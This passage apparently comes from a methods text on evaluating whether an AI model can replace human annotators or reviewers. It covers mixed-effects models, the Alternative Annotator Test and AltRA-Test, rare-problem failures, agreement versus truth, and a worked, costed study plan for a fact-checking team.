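Suppose Ann judges 50 sentences and gets 90% right, while Ben judges 50 others and gets 70% right. Ben may be a worse judge or may have had harder sentences, and there is no way to tell which from the data. In a crossed design, both judge the same 100 sentences, so any difference in their scores must come from the judges or from chance. When there are too many items for everyone to judge them all, researchers can give each person a different but overlapping share. The overlaps link the judges, so even those who had no items in common can be compared.

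A mixed-effects model uses those links to estimate how good each judge is and how hard each item is at the same time. A simple version is

log-odds of a correct verdict = average for this kind of judge + this judge's offset + this item's offset.

The first term is a fixed effect, because the researcher wants its value for these specific kinds of judge, such as people and models. The offsets are random effects, because the researcher treats the judges and items as draws from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. The interval for the difference between people and the model then accounts for the sampling of both judges and items. The method also pulls extreme estimates towards the average, so a judge who gets 10 out of 10 isn't assumed to be perfect.

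This version assumes that the same items are hard for everyone. People and models often struggle with different items, so a better version lets an item be harder for one kind of judge than for another. No version can make a study with four or five judges reliable, because so few judges give a very poor estimate of how much judges vary.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to replace people with a model often have no gold labels, only several people's opinions. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test for this situation in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

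1. Leave one person out.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out. Whichever has more agreement wins the item, and equal agreement is a tie.
3. Calculate how often the model wins or ties, and how often the person does.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
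5. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's reduced figure.
6. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, suppose a model wins 12 of 100 items against one person, loses 18 and ties 70. The model wins or ties 82% of the time, and the person 88%. With the expert allowance, the model has to beat 68%, and its 82% is significantly higher (p of about 0.006). With the crowd-worker allowance, it has to beat 78%, and its 82% is not significantly higher (p of about 0.23).

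In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every data set when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Accepting slightly worse labels makes sense if they cost almost nothing, but the largest suggested allowance applies to experts, whose work may be the most dangerous to replace with something worse. In oversight, the allowance should depend on the harm a mistake could do as well as on wages.

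A model can pass the test while missing every rare problem. Suppose that 5 of 100 items contain a problem and three people catch all five. A model that never flags anything loses those five items and ties the other 95, so it wins or ties 95% of the time, against 100% for each person. It passes even with the crowd-worker allowance (p of about 0.012). Calderon and colleagues noticed this kind of failure in ratings of summaries, where 89% of the labels were the top score, and suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. Anyone who uses the test to choose a monitor should do so. Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could make a model pass by comparing it with weak annotators, and recommend always reporting how well the people agree with each other.

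*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every item. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures chance-corrected agreement before and after. It repeats this on hundreds of resampled versions of the data, and the model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of them. The model that never flags anything no longer passes when problems are rare, because it would lower the agreement score from 1 to about 0.48.

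Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, some of them recent, on 20 data sets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). When each model used whichever prompt did best, they passed in 95 (47%), but this overstates their performance because the prompts were chosen using the test items. The results depended mainly on the task. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging persuasion.

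### Agreement is not truth

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that copies the human majority vote on every item gets a perfect score in their test. A model that is more accurate than the majority can't score higher and may fail the test.

Suppose three crowd workers check 100 sentences, 20 of which are false. All three miss the same 12 false sentences because they rely on the same outdated web page. Each also makes four mistakes that the other two don't. One model copies the workers' majority vote, and another is always right.

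| | Copies the majority | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 100% |
| False sentences caught | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Items won against each worker | 4 | 4 |
| Items lost | 0 | 12 |
| Items tied | 96 | 84 |
| Result with an allowance of 0.1 | Pass | Fail |

The perfect model fails because it disagrees with the workers on the sentences they all got wrong. Its verdicts on those sentences would be the most valuable in the set to an overseer.

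Agreement is better evidence of truth when people are mostly right and their mistakes differ. Omar and colleagues could check this on a set of photographs that already had official labels, which individual people matched 94% of the time. Of nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But this result is weak evidence about tasks on which people make the same mistakes, which is where developers most need a better judge.

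If gold labels exist, Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing the model and each person with those labels and setting the allowance to zero. The result is the share of people the model significantly beats. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

### Items with more than one defensible label

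On some items, informed people disagree because the question has no single answer. Ying and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how supportive this remark was: "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The average rating was 69 and ratings varied widely, but the benchmark accepted only "unsupportive" as an answer.

Scoring such items against a majority label rewards false certainty. If six of ten experts call a sentence misleading, a judge who gives a 60% probability has a squared error of 0.16 against the majority label, and one who gives 100% has an error of 0. Scored against each of the ten opinions, the first judge's average error is 0.24 and the second's is 0.40. An evaluator could also accept any answer that a certain share of experts defend, as long as that share is fixed before the test.

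Some disagreement, however, comes from inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves when they see the same two answers in the opposite order. People did so on about 33% of the harder comparisons, and the best models on nearly a quarter. Someone who changes their mind when the order changes hasn't given two defensible labels. Evaluators can distinguish inconsistency from differences of opinion by showing each person some items twice.

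If different groups hold different views, a model can pass Omar and colleagues' test by agreeing with the largest group. In their simulations, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest running the test separately within each group or, when group membership is unknown, using a stricter version that also fails a model for making the labels more uniform than people's were.

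### A worked study plan

Suppose a company employs reviewers to flag false sentences in its chatbot's answers, about 20% of which are false. It wants to know whether a model, or a hybrid of model and reviewer, should take over.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Items | 600 sentences drawn at random from recent answers, so about 120 are false |
| Gold labels | Two outside fact-checkers per sentence, and a third for disputes |
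| People | 24 of the company's reviewers, chosen at random, with 150 sentences each |
| Time and tools | Reviewers: web search and about five minutes a sentence, as at work. Model: the same search engine |
| Thresholds | Fixed in advance on 200 other labelled sentences |
| Hybrid | The model decides, except on the fifth of sentences it is least sure about, which go to one reviewer |
| Pooling | None: one reviewer's verdict against one run of the model |
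| Primary score | 5 × misses + false alarms, per 100 sentences |

The fact-checkers work without seeing any judge's verdict. After the test, they recheck the sentences on which most reviewers or the model disagreed with the gold label, and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers and the model are told that about 20% of sentences are false and that a miss is as bad as five false alarms. The company uses the 200 extra sentences to choose the model's prompt, its threshold and the cut-off for routing, and the reviewers practise on 40 of those sentences with the answers shown.

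Six reviewers judge each sentence, in overlapping sets. The hybrid needs no verdicts of its own, because the company can look up what those reviewers said about the sentences the model was unsure of. (This assumes they would judge the same way if they saw only difficult sentences, which the company should check before relying on the hybrid.)

A reviewer with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10% would miss 6 false sentences in 100 and flag 8 true ones, for a score of 38. A model with a TPR of 80% and the same FPR would score 28. The planned analysis compares the model with the reviewers first, then the hybrid with the model. It resamples both reviewers and sentences to get an interval for each difference, and fits separate mixed-effects models for the TPR and the FPR. Any improvement from the hybrid also has to be large enough to justify about 100 minutes of a reviewer's time for every 100 sentences.

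If reviewers' TPRs vary by 8 points, and the model's lead varies by 40 points from one false sentence to another, the standard error of the difference between model and reviewers would be about 4 points. A true lead of 10 points would probably be statistically significant. Doubling the number of reviewers would barely help, because the 120 false sentences are the main source of uncertainty.

The costs below assume $30 an hour for reviewers, $60 for fact-checkers and $80 for analysts.

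| Cost | Hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels for the test, with the second look | 370 | 22,200 |
| Gold labels for the 200 extra sentences | 110 | 6,600 |
| Reviewers, including practice | 380 | 11,400 |
| Model runs | | 1,000 |
| Design and analysis | 120 | 9,600 |
| Total | | 50,800 |

More than half of the money goes to gold labels. The cost of the reviewers depends on how fast they work. The graduate-level judges in Feng and colleagues' study took 7.3 minutes to compare two chatbot answers of clearly different quality and 10.4 minutes when the answers were similar. At ten minutes a sentence, the reviewers would cost $22,800. Online participants are cheaper (Ying and colleagues paid theirs $15 an hour), but they aren't the people who might be replaced.

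Other researchers might reasonably recruit different people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a claim about people in general. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, recruited 24 specialists, had at least two of them attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two attempts will average about 5.6 points above the mean, so a model should also get two attempts.

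The base rate is also debatable. If half of the sentences were false, the study would have 300 false sentences instead of 120 and would estimate the TPR much more precisely. But the fact-checkers would have to label more sentences to find that many false ones, and the reviewers would probably judge differently from how they do at work. A company that prefers to show reviewers the model's evidence would need a second set of verdicts, because people can't judge a sentence afresh once they have already judged it.

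The company might also accept a slightly worse model because it is so much cheaper. This standard takes far more data to test, though it seems easier to meet. To have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good model is no more than 3 units worse, the study would need roughly 12 times as many sentences and reviewers.
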